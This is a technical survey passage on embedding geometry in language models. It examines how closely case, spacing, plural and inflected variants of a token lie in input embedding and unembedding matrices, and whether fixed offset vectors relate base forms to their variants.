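Raw cosines are hard to interpret when all rows share a large common part. *Kronecker Embeddings* reports the average raw cosine between input embeddings in six models, including 0.45 in SmolLM2-135M, 0.13 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3-Base. The first two models use the same matrix for input embeddings and unembedding, so their figures also describe the stored unembedding rows. A cosine of 0.45 between two variants would be average in SmolLM2 but far above average in DeepSeek.

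The length of the mean vector is a poorer guide to this problem because it depends on the scale of the matrix. *Kronecker Embeddings* calls OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as Llama 3.2 1B, meaning that its vectors favour some directions far more. This comparison is based on the lengths of their mean vectors, 22 and 0.35. But if all vectors in a matrix have length r and their mean is m, their average cosine is about |m|²/r². The average cosine in GPT-OSS-120B is only 0.05, so its vectors must be roughly 100 long, and the part they share is small by comparison.

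Subtracting the mean does not remove everything that unrelated tokens share. According to *Kronecker Embeddings*, Mu and Viswanath found in 2018 that word vectors also share a few dominant directions that reflect word frequency more than meaning. They recommended removing these directions along with the mean. But a direction that separates frequent from rare tokens may also separate " now" from " NOW", and removing it would make these variants look closer than they are in the space the model uses.

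Cosine ignores row length, which also affects the logits. Suppose that one row has length 1, another has length 2, and their cosine is 0.6. A hidden state of length 1 that points along the shorter row gives the longer row's token a logit of 1.2 and the shorter row's own token a logit of only 1. Euclidean distance takes length into account, but it also reflects the differences in length between the rows of frequent and rare forms.

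The choice of random pairs matters for the same reason. Most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare, so two tokens drawn at random are usually both rare. Such pairs are a poor baseline for a common word and its capitalised form, because any similarity or difference might come from frequency alone.

Tokens that almost never occur in the training text cause the most misleading clusters. In an untied model, the input embedding of such a token keeps its random initial direction, so it resembles no other embedding in particular. Its unembedding row still changes at every training step, and early in training it moves almost exactly like the rows of all other tokens that never appear as the next token. These rows can therefore end up nearly parallel even though the tokens are unrelated.

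Centring leaves barely trained rows close together if they all differ from the mean row in the same way. Researchers therefore have to leave out the tokens for these rows, identifying them by their counts in the training data or, when the data are not public, in a large sample of similar text.

### Cosines in 45 language models

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured how similar unrelated tokens usually are. For each of 45 open models, Guha computed the raw cosines between pairs of input embeddings, then took the mean plus two standard deviations as the threshold between incidental and meaningful similarity. Guha calls this threshold a heuristic.

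The threshold is below 0.1 in 31 of the models and above 0.2 in the other 14. The table gives some examples.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 0.060 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | 0.063 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | 0.086 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2,560 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 0.282 |
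| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | 0.999 |

The same cosine therefore means different things in different models. A value of 0.15 is unusually high in Qwen3 8B but ordinary in Qwen3 4B. In Gemma 7B, even two variants with a cosine of 0.99 would fall below the threshold.

Nearly all models in the high group are tied, and Qwen3's tied 4B model and untied 8B model are in different groups. Tying doesn't fully explain the split, since Gemma 3 12B is tied but is in the low group. Vector size doesn't fully explain it either, since TinyLlama and Llama 3.2 1B have vectors of the same size but very different thresholds. Guha leaves the cause open.

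A common direction explains only part of the high cosines. Combining Guha's threshold for Llama 3.2 1B with the average cosine of 0.13 from *Kronecker Embeddings* gives a standard deviation of about 0.08, compared with 0.02 for random vectors of 2,048 numbers. The cosines are therefore more spread out than chance would produce, as well as higher on average.

Guha's threshold describes the background distribution of cosines and is too low to identify variants. If the cosines followed a normal distribution, 2.3% of pairs would exceed it. In Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token would then have about 730 neighbours on average, far more than any word has variants. Showing that two rows are close requires a much stricter standard.

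The thresholds for untied models also do not apply to their unembedding rows. Guha found that the input embedding and unembedding matrices of these models have noticeably different distributions of cosines, and that a token's rows in the two matrices are largely perpendicular. The distributions for tied models resemble those for the unembedding rows of untied models. The unembedding rows of a model in the low group may therefore have a much less orderly background than its threshold suggests.

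### A fair test of closeness

A fair test compares pairs of variants with other pairs of rows from the same matrix. It needs three kinds of comparison pair, because each accounts for a different reason two rows might be close.

| Pair to compare with " now" and " Now" | Example | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Random words with matching frequencies | " here" and " Good" | Common direction, row length and frequency |
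| Synonyms | " big" and " Large" | Shared meaning |
| Unrelated words with similar spelling | " nation" and " Notion" | Shared letters |

The second word in each example is capitalized because " Now" is. If both words were lowercase, they would match in case while the variants do not, which could make the comparison pair look too close. The synonyms and similarly spelled words should also match the variants in frequency, as far as the vocabulary allows.

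Before measuring unembedding rows, researchers should fold in the gain of the final normalization layer, leave out barely trained tokens and subtract the mean of the remaining rows. For each pair of variants, they can then draw, say, 1,000 random pairs and record the share that are closer together than the variants. Unlike a raw cosine, this share has the same meaning in Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B. They should average the results within each word before averaging over the vocabulary, because a word with six forms contributes 15 pairs that are not independent.

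The test is worth repeating with centred cosine, Euclidean distance and the causal distance. If variants are closer than the comparison pairs by all three measures, the result does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If they are closer only by cosine, one possible reason is a difference in row length. Yao and colleagues add that a geometric result should hold across several training runs before anyone generalises it beyond one model. Public models usually come from a single run, so agreement between separately trained model families is often the best available substitute.

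An untied model needs two full runs of the test, one on the input embeddings and one on the unembedding rows, each with its own comparison pairs and results. The gain of the final normalisation applies only to the unembedding run. For a tied model, a run on the stored matrix describes the input embeddings, and a second run with the gain folded in describes the rows as the model uses them to score tokens.

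## Which case, space and plural variants lie near each other

In trained models, the vectors closest to a common word's vector usually belong to the same word with different capitalization, spacing or punctuation. Plurals and other inflected forms are often close too, though they tend to be less close. The variants' vectors still differ substantially, with typical cosines of only about 0.4 to 0.5, and a model that has to treat the variants as one token makes worse predictions.

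Most of this evidence comes from input embeddings. Only one of the studies discussed here examined the unembedding rows of an untied model, and it gives examples but no counts.

### The nearest neighbours of a word

Rohan Shravan's *Kronecker Embeddings* makes the broadest comparison. Shravan used centred cosine to find the five nearest neighbours of 20 probe words in the input embeddings of six open models, which have 135 million to 671 billion parameters. The probes were five words from each of the "run", "compute" and "magnet" families, and five nouns ending in "-tion".

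In DeepSeek-V3-Base, all five neighbours of "run" differed from it only in capitals, spacing or punctuation (one was ".run"), so "running", "runner" and "ran" were not among them. The list for Llama 3.2 1B was much the same.

Shravan summarises these lists with a score called loose morph@5. It ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation at either end of a token, then gives the share of the five neighbours that still differ from the probe. The score ranges from 0, when all five are variants of the probe in this narrow sense, to 1, when none are. It is loose because "runs", "rund" and "table" all count equally as different from "run". A matrix of random numbers scores about 1.

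One minus the score gives the share of variants among the five neighbours:

| Model | Matrices | Variants among the five neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | tied | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | tied | 54% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | tied, according to Shravan | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | untied | 46% |
| SmolLM2-135M | tied | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | untied | 35% |

In the tied models, the result also applies to the stored unembedding rows, before the gain of the final normalisation is folded in. Gemma, Llama and SmolLM2 are the safer evidence, because GPT-OSS-120B's label as a tied model needs checking against its configuration file. The tied models are also the best indirect evidence here about the unembedding rows of untied models, because Lopardo and colleagues found that tied matrices resemble those rows more than they resemble untied input embeddings.

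Shravan suggests that DeepSeek's low share of variants may come from its untied matrices and its large amount of code. But SmolLM2 has tied matrices and almost the same share, so tying alone does not explain the differences.

The average over all six models is 46%, which probably understates the clustering. When a tokenizer splits a probe into pieces, Shravan uses the average of the pieces' vectors. Several words in the "magnet" family share the piece " magnet", so their averages lie close to that piece and to each other, and the score counts these neighbours as different words. The "compute" family has a milder form of the same problem. In the "run" and "-tion" families, which don't have this problem, 68% of the neighbours were variants, so the other two families must have averaged about 24%.

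A share of 68% may be close to the maximum. Land and Meister found that common words in GPT-4's vocabulary have 4.2 of the six possible forms on average. A probe with that many forms has 3.2 other forms, which can fill at most 64% of the five places. Forms with punctuation, such as ".run", raise this limit somewhat. Shravan does not report how many variants of each probe the vocabularies contain, so the exact limit is unknown.

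The test is demanding in that each search covers the whole vocabulary, so a variant among the five neighbours is closer to the probe than nearly every synonym and similarly spelled word. But the 68% is based on only ten hand-picked English words from two families. The "run" example in DeepSeek is also unusually clear, since variants made up only 35% of the neighbours across that model's 20 probes.

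### Where inflected forms come in

"Running" may be close to "run" even though it is not among the five nearest neighbours of "run". If five variants of "run" fill those places, "running" could still be sixth among more than 100,000 tokens.

Shravan also tested inflected forms with a stricter score, the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours that appear on a hand-made list of about 12 members of its family. The test covered 48 words in two small models that Shravan had trained, but not in the six public ones. One of the two was an ordinary tied model with GPT-2's architecture and 124 million parameters, trained on 2.5 billion tokens. Because its embedding and unembedding weights are tied, the result also applies to its stored unembedding rows.

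In this model, 28% of the ten nearest neighbours were on the family lists, and 10% were variants in capitals, spacing or punctuation. At least 18% of the neighbours were therefore other members of the family, even if the lists included those variants. The neighbours of "nation" included "Nation" and another spelling of the word, as well as "world", "population" and "regime".

These results differ from those for the public models, where variants dominated the lists. A likely reason is that Shravan's model had much less training. SmolLM2-135M is about the same size but was trained on 2 trillion tokens, 800 times as many. It had about 1.8 variants among the five neighbours, compared with 1.0 among ten in Shravan's model. Rare forms such as "NATION" need a lot of text before their vectors move far from their random starting values. The two tests used different words and vocabularies, so the comparison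 is only suggestive.

Guha found a similar pattern by looking up the nearest neighbour of every token in a model's input embeddings. Some tokens are the nearest neighbour of more than ten others. These tokens are typically at the centre of a group of capitalised and inflected forms, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". A word has at most six forms that differ only in capitals and a leading space, so a group of more than ten must also contain inflected forms, forms with punctuation or other words. Guha does not report how many of each kind the groups contain.

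The variants in such a group need not all be equally close to each other. For example, "Cats" and "CAT" can both have "cat" as their nearest neighbour but be far from each other.

### Clusters in an untied unembedding matrix

The most direct evidence about unembedding rows comes from *Enhancing Lexicon-Based Text Embeddings with Large Language Models*, a study of text search. In it, Lei and colleagues developed LENS, a method that represents a text by a list of scores, one for each group of related tokens. They formed the groups by clustering the rows of Mistral 7B's output matrix. The model is untied, so this clustering did not use the input embeddings.

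LENS groups the rows of Mistral's unembedding matrix with k-means, which assigns each row to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the mean of its rows, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the main version of LENS has 8,000 clusters, so the average cluster contains four tokens. The table shows some of the published examples.

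| Tokens in one cluster | Relation |
|---|---|
| review, Review, reviews, reviewed, Reviews | capitals and inflection |
| fit, FIT, fits, fitting, fitted | capitals and inflection |
| comfort, ␣comfort, comfortable | leading space and derived form |
| educ, education, Educ, Education, educational, Edu | capitals, derived form and word pieces |
| guy, guys, Guy, dude | capitals, plural and synonym |
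| quickly, rapid, rapidly, swift | synonyms and derived form |

Lei and colleagues chose these examples and do not report how many variants across the vocabulary share a cluster, but there are too many examples to be chance. If every cluster had four tokens, about one in 10,000 random pairs of tokens would share a cluster. Only a handful of the vocabulary's near-duplicate pairs would then be clustered together by chance, whereas the published examples alone contain about 30.

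In other examples, variants of a word are in separate clusters. "Fast" and "fast" share one cluster, but "faster" and "fastest" are in another. "COUNT" is apart from "count" and "Count", and "tom" is apart from "Tom" and "Tommy". One cluster contains both "weather" and "rather", which have similar spellings but unrelated meanings.

Synonyms can share a cluster without being as close to each other as variants are. By Schäfer and colleagues' count, merging all near duplicates would reduce Mistral's vocabulary by 37%, to about 20,000 entries. With only 8,000 clusters, k-means has to put many of these entries together, even if each word's variants form a tight group of their own. It also assigns every row to a cluster, however far the row is from the centre.

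In tests with a tenth of the training data, LENS's text representations performed better with the rows grouped into 2,000, 8,000 or 16,000 clusters than with all 32,000 original rows. But tasks such as search and classification depend mostly on a text's topic and rarely on its capital letters. Without a comparison with random groups of tokens, it is also unclear how much of the gain came from grouping similar rows and how much from having fewer scores.

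For untied models, neighbour lists for input embeddings cannot show how tightly variants cluster in unembedding space, so researchers need to measure the unembedding rows themselves. Press and Wolf's rankings of word pairs from the two untied matrices agreed only weakly. Guha's finding that a token's input and unembedding vectors are nearly perpendicular is less informative, because a rotated copy of a matrix has exactly the same neighbours as the original.

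### The average similarity of near duplicates

Schäfer and colleagues averaged cosine similarities over a whole vocabulary rather than over selected words. In their small transformer, pairs that differ in a space, a capital or a plural ending all averaged around 0.4, compared with about 0.8 for the perfect duplicates they had created.

They do not state which matrix the 0.4 comes from. Like the 0.8, it was probably measured on the input embeddings of an untied model, so the unembedding rows may give a different value.

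Random vectors with 768 numbers, the size this model uses, typically have cosines within about 0.04 of zero. A cosine of 0.4 is therefore far above chance, though still far below the 1 that identical vectors would have.

Two vectors of length r are about 1.1 r apart if their cosine is 0.4, and 0.63 r apart if it is 0.8. For "run" and "RUN" in the public models, Shravan gives a centred cosine of about 0.5, which corresponds to a distance of about r.

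A variant with a moderate cosine to a word, such as 0.5, can still be its nearest neighbour, because in a space with thousands of dimensions most tokens are nearly perpendicular to the word after centring.

The equal averages for spaces, capitals and plurals can be consistent with Shravan's lists, where "Run" was closer to "run" than "runs" was, because the two studies covered different sets of words. Schäfer and colleagues counted every near-duplicate pair in the vocabulary, including rare tokens and word fragments, while Shravan's clean families contained ten common words. Similarity can also vary widely within each type, which an average doesn't show. Schäfer and colleagues give no comparable averages for synonyms or for unrelated tokens of matching frequency, so it is unclear how much of the 0.4 is specific to variants.

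### What a model loses when variants are merged

If near duplicates were interchangeable, a model should do at least as well with one token per group. Schäfer and colleagues tested this by replacing each group with a single token before training. They merged space, capital and plural variants separately, then all three together.

The table gives the perplexities. Those for the original vocabulary again use the summed probabilities of the forms in each group. Because the groups differ, results are comparable only within a column.

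| Vocabulary and training data | Space | Capitals | Plural | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all data | 21.80 | 21.50 | 21.56 | 20.99 |
| Original, 95% of the data | 22.00 | 21.71 | 21.77 | 21.56 |
| Original, 90% of the data | 22.21 | 21.91 | 21.97 | 21.76 |
| Merged, all data | 22.14 | 21.87 | 21.82 | 22.08 |
| Merged with marker vectors, all data | 21.92 | 21.45 | 21.59 | 21.15 |

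Every merge made predictions worse. Schäfer and colleagues estimate that merging any single type did as much harm as training on 5% to 10% less data. Interpolating between the rows gives about 8% for spaces, 9% for capitals and 6% for plurals. These differences are too small to rank the types, because repeated runs of the same model varied by about as much.

Merging all three types did more damage. The perplexity of 22.08 is clearly worse than that of the original vocabulary with 90% of the data. It is uncertain how much lost data this is equivalent to, because the comparison values in that column are odd. Removing the first 5% of the data raised perplexity by 0.57 there, but by only about 0.2 in the other columns. The combined merge removed 29% of the vocabulary. If those tokens had been perfect duplicates, perplexity should have fallen by about 0.2, but it rose by 1.09.

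This does not mean that the unembedding rows of variants must be far apart, because merging variants also removes information from the context. A capital letter can show that a sentence has just begun or that a word is a name, and a plural noun makes "are" more likely than "is". Even a perfect model would make worse predictions without these clues.

A further experiment by Schäfer and colleagues gives some indication of how much merging harms performance on the output side. They merged only half of the near duplicates and compared the rise in average loss on merged tokens with the rise on other tokens.

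| Type of variant | Merged tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Capitals | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Plural | 0.010 | 0.009 |

The other tokens kept their own unembedding rows, yet the model predicted them almost as badly as the merged ones, so most of the increase in loss probably came from the poorer context. For capitals and plurals, sharing a row added only about 0.001 to the loss, so one row was nearly enough to predict that some form of the word would come next. For spaces, sharing a row added 0.004, which is consistent with many of these pairs being different words.

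However, the margins are small and have no error estimates, and the experiment did not fully separate the effects on inputs from those on outputs. A real language model, unlike one with a shared row, also has to predict whether "now" or "Now" comes next.

### Restoring the difference with one shared vector

Schäfer and colleagues trained one extra input vector for each type of variant to restore some of the information lost in merging, but left the output side merged. In the model with merged capitals, for example, "now" and "Now" shared an input embedding, and the model added the same extra vector whenever a word was capitalised in the text.

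This recovered most of the lost performance (last row of the perplexity table). When only one type was merged, the results over four runs did not differ significantly from those with the original vocabulary. When all three types were merged, three extra vectors recovered about 85% of the loss, but the model remained significantly worse than the original.

When a model reads text, a word vector plus one shared vector for "capitalised" works nearly as well as a separate vector for every capitalised form. This result covers only input embeddings, and it does not prove that ordinary training produces a constant difference between the forms, which is a stronger claim that needs its own test.

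The repaired models also did not gain the benefit that merging perfect duplicates would bring. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the differences within a type vary too much for one vector to capture. "Now" may differ from "now" mainly in its position in the sentence, while "Apple" can be a company and "apple" is usually a fruit.

### Pairs that differ only in a leading space

Space variants need separate treatment because only about half of them are clearly copies of the same word. In their inspection of 100 random pairs, Schäfer and colleagues compared the first occurrence of each token in the training text. The 53 pairs with closely similar meanings included three common situations:

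- The word is part of a compound, as "writing" is in "handwriting".
- It follows a hyphen, as "held" does in "long-held".
- It follows a bracket or quotation mark, as "wide" does in "(wide".

The other 47 were either clearly different, like " he" and the "he" in "breathe", or short fragments such as "sche", which occurs in both "schemed" and "Nietzsche".

With 100 pairs, the true share of similar pairs could plausibly be between 43% and 63%. A single occurrence may also misrepresent a token. In the training data, "he" without a space might be part of "breathe" in one place and begin a quotation in another. All these uses share one row, so it can be partly similar to the row of " he".

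The average cosine of 0.4 for space pairs therefore covers both copies of a word and unrelated fragments. If the 47 dissimilar or unclear pairs had cosines near zero, the 53 similar ones would average about 0.75, making true space variants much closer than capital or plural variants. This is only an upper estimate, because Schäfer and colleagues do not report cosines for the two groups separately, and unrelated pairs could also have positive cosines, for instance if both tokens are common.

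The share of true copies probably also depends on the vocabulary. Their vocabulary had about 16,000 tokens and came from books. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more has room for more whole words without a leading space, and code often contains such words after a full stop or bracket, as in ".run". More of its longer tokens without a space may therefore be true copies, but short ones such as "he" and "us" remain ambiguous.

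### Capitals that change the meaning

Schäfer and colleagues consider pairs that differ only in capitalization generally close in meaning, but some are different words. " us" is a pronoun, while " US" is usually a country. " may" is usually a verb, while " May" is often a month. Such words appear in different contexts. For example, " US" often follows "the", and " us" often follows "of" or "let". The difference between the unembedding rows of such a pair has to encode the change of word as well as the capitalization, so we expect the rows to be further apart than those of " now" and " Now".

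The separation is rarely complete, because a token's spelling does not determine its meaning. " US" is the pronoun in a headline such as "JOIN US", and "May" is the verb at the start of a question. Each row therefore has to fit a mixture of meanings, and the overlap can bring the rows of " us" and " US" somewhat closer than their dictionary meanings would suggest.

Neighbour scores that ignore capitals cannot distinguish case variants of one word from different words whose spellings differ only in capitals. Loose morph@5 would count " US" as a variant of " us", just as it counts " Run" as a variant of " run". Schäfer and colleagues use the same rule to form their capital groups, so their average cosine and merging results also include pairs like " US" and " us".

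Shravan gives further examples from computing. "Swift" is a programming language and "SWIFT" a banking network, "rust" can be a language and "RUST" a NASA system, and "go" can be a language and "GO" a board game. Shravan says ordinary input embeddings collapse these distinctions, but that is too strong as a general claim, because even "run" and "RUN", which mean the same thing, have a cosine of only about 0.5. *Kronecker Embeddings* gives no cosines for the pairs with different meanings, so it is unclear whether they are further apart than ordinary capital variants.

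## Whether one fixed offset leads from a base form to its variants

The difference between the vectors of two variants could be regular even if the vectors are far apart. If the same offset led from " walk" to " walked", from " jump" to " jumped", and so on for other verbs, adding it to the vector for " look" would give the vector for " looked".

Two verbs in a toy model with rows of two numbers show how this can happen:

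| Verb | Base form | Past tense | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | (2, 0) | (2, 3) | (0, 3) |
| jump | (1, 1) | (1, 4) | (0, 3) |

The unembedding row for " walk" is 1.4 away from the row for " jump" and 3 away from the row for " walked", so its nearest neighbour is a different verb. Even so, the same vector leads from each verb to its past tense.

In real models the differences vary from word to word, so researchers average them. For a change t, such as the past tense, the offset vector is

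o_t = (1 / n) Σ (u_w − u_b)

where the sum runs over n pairs of a changed form w and its base form b. Adding the offset to the row of a base form gives a composed row, and the logit of the composed row has two terms:

h · (u_b + o_t) = h · u_b + h · o_t

If " look" has the row (3, 1) and the past-tense offset is (0, 3), the composed row for " looked" is (3, 4). For the hidden state (1, 0.5), the base form contributes 3.5 to the logit and the offset contributes 1.5. A form with two changes, such as " Walked", has two offsets, one for the past tense and one for the capital.

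Unlike a cosine, exact equality of the differences does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

### A part for the word and a part for the form

If offsets were exact, every row would be the sum of a part for the word, u_b, and a part for the form, o_t. The form part alone would then set the odds between a changed form and its base form:

p(changed form) / p(base form) = exp(h · o_t)

With one fixed offset, the odds of a variant against its base form would be the same for every word. In the toy example they are exp(1.5), so each past tense is about 4.5 times as likely as its base form. If the vocabulary contained every form of every word, the softmax would split into two independent choices, one of the word and one of the form.

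A single plural offset cannot match the preferences in real text, because it would favor the same form, singular or plural, for every noun in a given context. After "She closed her", " eyes" is more likely than " eye", but " mouth" is more likely than " mouths".

Park and colleagues use a weaker definition, in which the differences share a direction but can vary in length. They prove that the log-odds of a pair are then α (h · g), where g is the shared direction and α is a positive number that depends on the pair. The context can therefore affect some nouns more strongly than others. But the log-odds still have the same sign for all nouns in a given context, so " eyes" and " mouth" contradict this definition too, if it must hold exactly.

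A row therefore needs a third part, a remainder r that belongs to the individual form:

u_w = u_b + o_t + r_w

Suppose that for a hidden state h, the log-odds of plural over singular are +5 for "eyes" and −5 for "mouths". The offset contributes equally to both, so the gap of 10 must come from the two remainders, which must be at least 10 / |h| apart. If h has length 64, that distance is only 0.16. So a remainder that barely affects the cosine between two rows can determine which form the model writes.

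### Asking a model to name a composed vector

Reif and colleagues tested offsets on a large scale. They took pairs of base and variant forms from UniMorph, a database of word forms in many languages, and added capitalization rules. They used only pairs that differ by a single change and in which each form has its own token. For each change, they computed one offset for the input embeddings and another for the unembedding rows.

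Their accuracy figures cover only the input embeddings. The English tests used Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B, which all have separate input embedding and unembedding matrices, so the figures do not apply to the unembedding rows.

To test a composed input vector, Reif and colleagues wrote a prompt that repeats a placeholder four times, separated by commas, and put the vector in the placeholder's position. If the model processes the vector as "walked", it should continue the list with "walked". In a second, more lenient version, they passed the composed vector through the model on its own and took the hidden state after each of the first ten layers. They then put each hidden state into the same prompt and counted a success if at least one produced the right word.

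The table gives the results for Llama 3. The "direct" columns are for the composed vector itself, and the "layers" columns are for the more lenient version.

| Change | Own token, direct | Own token, layers | No own token, direct | No own token, layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letter | 80% of 6,000 | 89% | 72% of 8,400 | 85% |
| Plural noun | 92% of 800 | 96% | 30% of 3,400 | 56% |
| Plural noun or verb with "-s" | 87% of 1,600 | 91% | 43% of 2,100 | 75% |
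| Past tense | 71% of 600 | 81% | 9% of 2,900 | 29% |
| Past participle | 64% of 14 | 93% | 14% of 21 | 38% |
| "-ing" form | 83% of 200 | 93% | 17% of 3,200 | 34% |
| Comparative | 40% of 30 | 83% | 3% of 400 | 36% |
| All derivations | 31% of 51 | 45% | 0% of 31,400 | 3% |

For words with their own token, one offset per change is usually enough for the model to recognise the intended form. The other two models gave similar results for common changes, with direct accuracy of 72% and 80% for capitals, 92% and 93% for plural nouns, and 65% and 74% for the past tense.

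The results for words without their own token are harder to interpret. The model has never received such a word as a single vector and must write it out as several tokens. A failure may therefore mean either that the offset is wrong or that the model cannot turn a good vector into the right spelling. Accuracy hardly falls for capitalized forms, but it drops from 71% to 9% for the past tense.

The naming test is also coarse, because a composed vector passes if the model identifies it as the right word, even if it differs considerably from that word's trained vector. The same limitation applies to the marker vectors that Schäfer and colleagues trained.

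Reif and colleagues also compared 13 models whose vocabularies contain about 8,000 to 44,000 English words. Offsets worked best in models with few English words, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and worst in those with many, such as Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 9B. They attribute this to models with large vocabularies learning more forms as separate items. But the models also differ in training data and size, and larger vocabularies contain rarer words, so vocabulary size may not be the only cause.

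The decline was stronger in tied models, where the tested vectors are also the stored unembedding rows. This suggests, though only indirectly, that unembedding rows follow fixed offsets less closely than input embeddings do.

### Composed rows on the output side

In the 2025 version of their paper, Reif and colleagues also replaced unembedding rows with composed ones and tested the models on standard benchmarks. They excluded derivations and every word that the model had failed to identify even in the lenient test. They replaced both the input embeddings and the unembedding rows of about 10,000 tokens in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and 7,800 in Qwen2.5.

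Reif and colleagues started from the average offsets and trained the input offsets on about 5 million tokens to reproduce the original model's predictions. They then trained the output offsets in the same way, with all other weights frozen. The experiment therefore shows how well the best fixed offsets they could find work, not how well the plain averages do.

The table gives the changes in benchmark scores, in percentage points. Four of the nine tasks used small subsets of the original benchmarks, so the third column averages the other five.

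| Model | All nine tasks | Without small subsets | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −0.8 | −3.2 | −8.3 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 | −2.5 | −5.4 | −5.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −2.4 | −4.1 | −8.6 | −9.3 |

Reif and colleagues call the average performance comparable to that of the original models. For Llama 3, that comparable average depends on gains of 3.3 and 6.9 points on two of the small subsets. These gains are probably noise, since nothing in the method should make a model better at these tasks.

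The losses are mostly in TriviaQA and SQuAD, two question-answering tasks in which the model must write the answer exactly. In most of the other tasks, the model chooses between given answers, so the choice between " eye" and " eyes" matters less. Reif and colleagues suggest that the last layers of the original model prepare the hidden state to separate a variant from its base form, and that composed rows no longer fit this hidden state. Missing remainders would have the same effect.

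A smaller comparison also suggests that composed vectors do more harm on the output side. When Reif and colleagues composed both the input embeddings and the unembedding rows, keeping the original vectors for words the model could not name raised average scores by 1.6 points. It made no difference when they composed only the input embeddings. They suggest that later layers can correct a poor input vector, but no layer follows the unembedding to correct a poor row. The 2025 version does not test composed unembedding rows with the original input embeddings, so it does not show how much the composed rows alone lower scores.

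For the version published in 2026, Reif and colleagues also trained small additional modules and applied the method to existing models and to models trained from scratch. They report freeing 10% to 40% of the vocabulary, compared with up to 10% in the earlier version, again with little effect on benchmarks.

According to a third-party summary of the 2026 version by Reif and colleagues, the additional modules are in the last eight layers, and Llama 3.1 8B's average score fell from 66.9 to 65.9. The loss on TriviaQA was 3.3 points, down from 8.3. If these figures are right, they support the idea of a mismatch between the last layers and the composed rows. But the modules can adapt the hidden state to the composed rows, so the improved result is weaker evidence about the rows that ordinary training produces.

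According to the same summary, a model with 124 million parameters trained from scratch on English did almost as well with a 42% smaller vocabulary, as its loss rose only from 1.08 to 1.09 bits per byte. In Spanish the loss rose much more, from 1.00 to 1.11. The model predicts the base form first and then the change given that form, so the odds of a plural can differ between "eye" and "mouth". This avoids the main weakness of a fixed offset, so the results do not test whether a fixed offset works.

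### Directions in Llama 2's unembedding rows

Park and colleagues studied unembedding rows directly. They used Llama 2 7B, which is untied, and took most of their word pairs from BATS, a public collection of word analogies. They could use only words that are single tokens in Llama 2, which left few pairs for many changes:

| Change | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Noun to plural | album, albums | 63 |
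| Verb to past tense | accept, accepted | 47 |
| Lowercase to capitalised | always, Always | 34 |
| Verb to "-s" form | accept, accepts | 32 |
| Verb to "-ing" form | add, adding | 31 |
| Adjective to comparative | bad, worse | 19 |
| Verb to "-er" noun | begin, beginner | 14 |
| Verb to "-able" adjective | accept, acceptable | 6 |

For each pair, they averaged the differences from all the other pairs with the same change and scaled the result to length 1. They then projected the pair's own difference onto that direction, using the causal inner product. Leaving the pair out of the average keeps it from influencing the direction it is compared with. As a baseline, they projected the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words onto the direction estimated from all pairs.

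All the changes in the table passed this test: real pairs aligned much more closely with the shared direction than random pairs did. Of the 27 concepts tested, including translations and semantic relations, only the relation between a thing and its part failed. The objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* concerns the right angles between different concept directions, so it does not undermine this result.

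But the test is easy to pass even if the shared direction makes up little of each difference. Under the causal inner product, the projections of random pairs onto any direction have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. The difference between two random rows of 4,096 numbers typically has a length of about 90. A pair with a projection of 14 would be ten standard deviations from the random average. Yet if its difference were 90 long, only about 2% of the squared length would lie along the shared direction. Variants are probably closer together than random words, which would make the share larger, but the share can't be calculated from the projection alone.

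The test also gives better evidence about the form part than about the word part. The average difference between changed forms and base forms equals the average changed row minus the average base row, so it does not depend on which form is paired with which word. In the toy example, pairing " walk" with " jumped" and " jump" with " walked" gives differences of (−1, 4) and (1, 2), which again average (0, 3). Mismatched pairs would therefore have the same average projection onto a given direction as correct pairs. Park and colleagues' result shows that past tenses differ from base forms in a common direction. Showing that " walked" and " walk" also share a word part requires checking that, after subtracting the offset, the rows of correct pairs are closer than those of mismatched pairs.

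In another experiment, Park and colleagues shifted the hidden state by a vector calculated from the capitalisation direction. As they expected, this made "King" more likely relative to "king" but left the odds of "queen" against "king" almost unchanged. They used 15 contexts, such as "Long live the", but adding a vector v to the hidden state changes the log-odds of two tokens by (u − u′) · v in every context, where u and u′ are the tokens' unembedding rows. The 15 contexts therefore amount to one test on one set of words. The test does show that capitalisation and word choice can vary separately in these rows.

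*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tested models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters on capitalising words or putting them in the past tense after seeing examples. It found that a key part of the mechanism was adding a vector to the hidden state, typically in the feedforward layers. For one added vector v to favour the past tense of many verbs over their base forms, the difference between each verb's past and base unembedding rows must have a positive dot product with v. A shared form direction would ensure this.

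In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) studied attention heads in Llama 2 7B, the components that carry information between positions. Some heads copy a word's meaning and others copy its literal form. Transforming hidden states with the weights of the form-copying heads made spelling arithmetic possible, such as "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing". With the weights of the meaning-copying heads, analogies such as "Athens" − "Greece" + "China" = "Beijing" gave the right nearest neighbour 80% of the time, compared with 47% for untransformed hidden states. These results suggest that the model keeps meaning and surface form partly separate while it processes a word, but they don't show whether the unembedding rows are divided in the same way.

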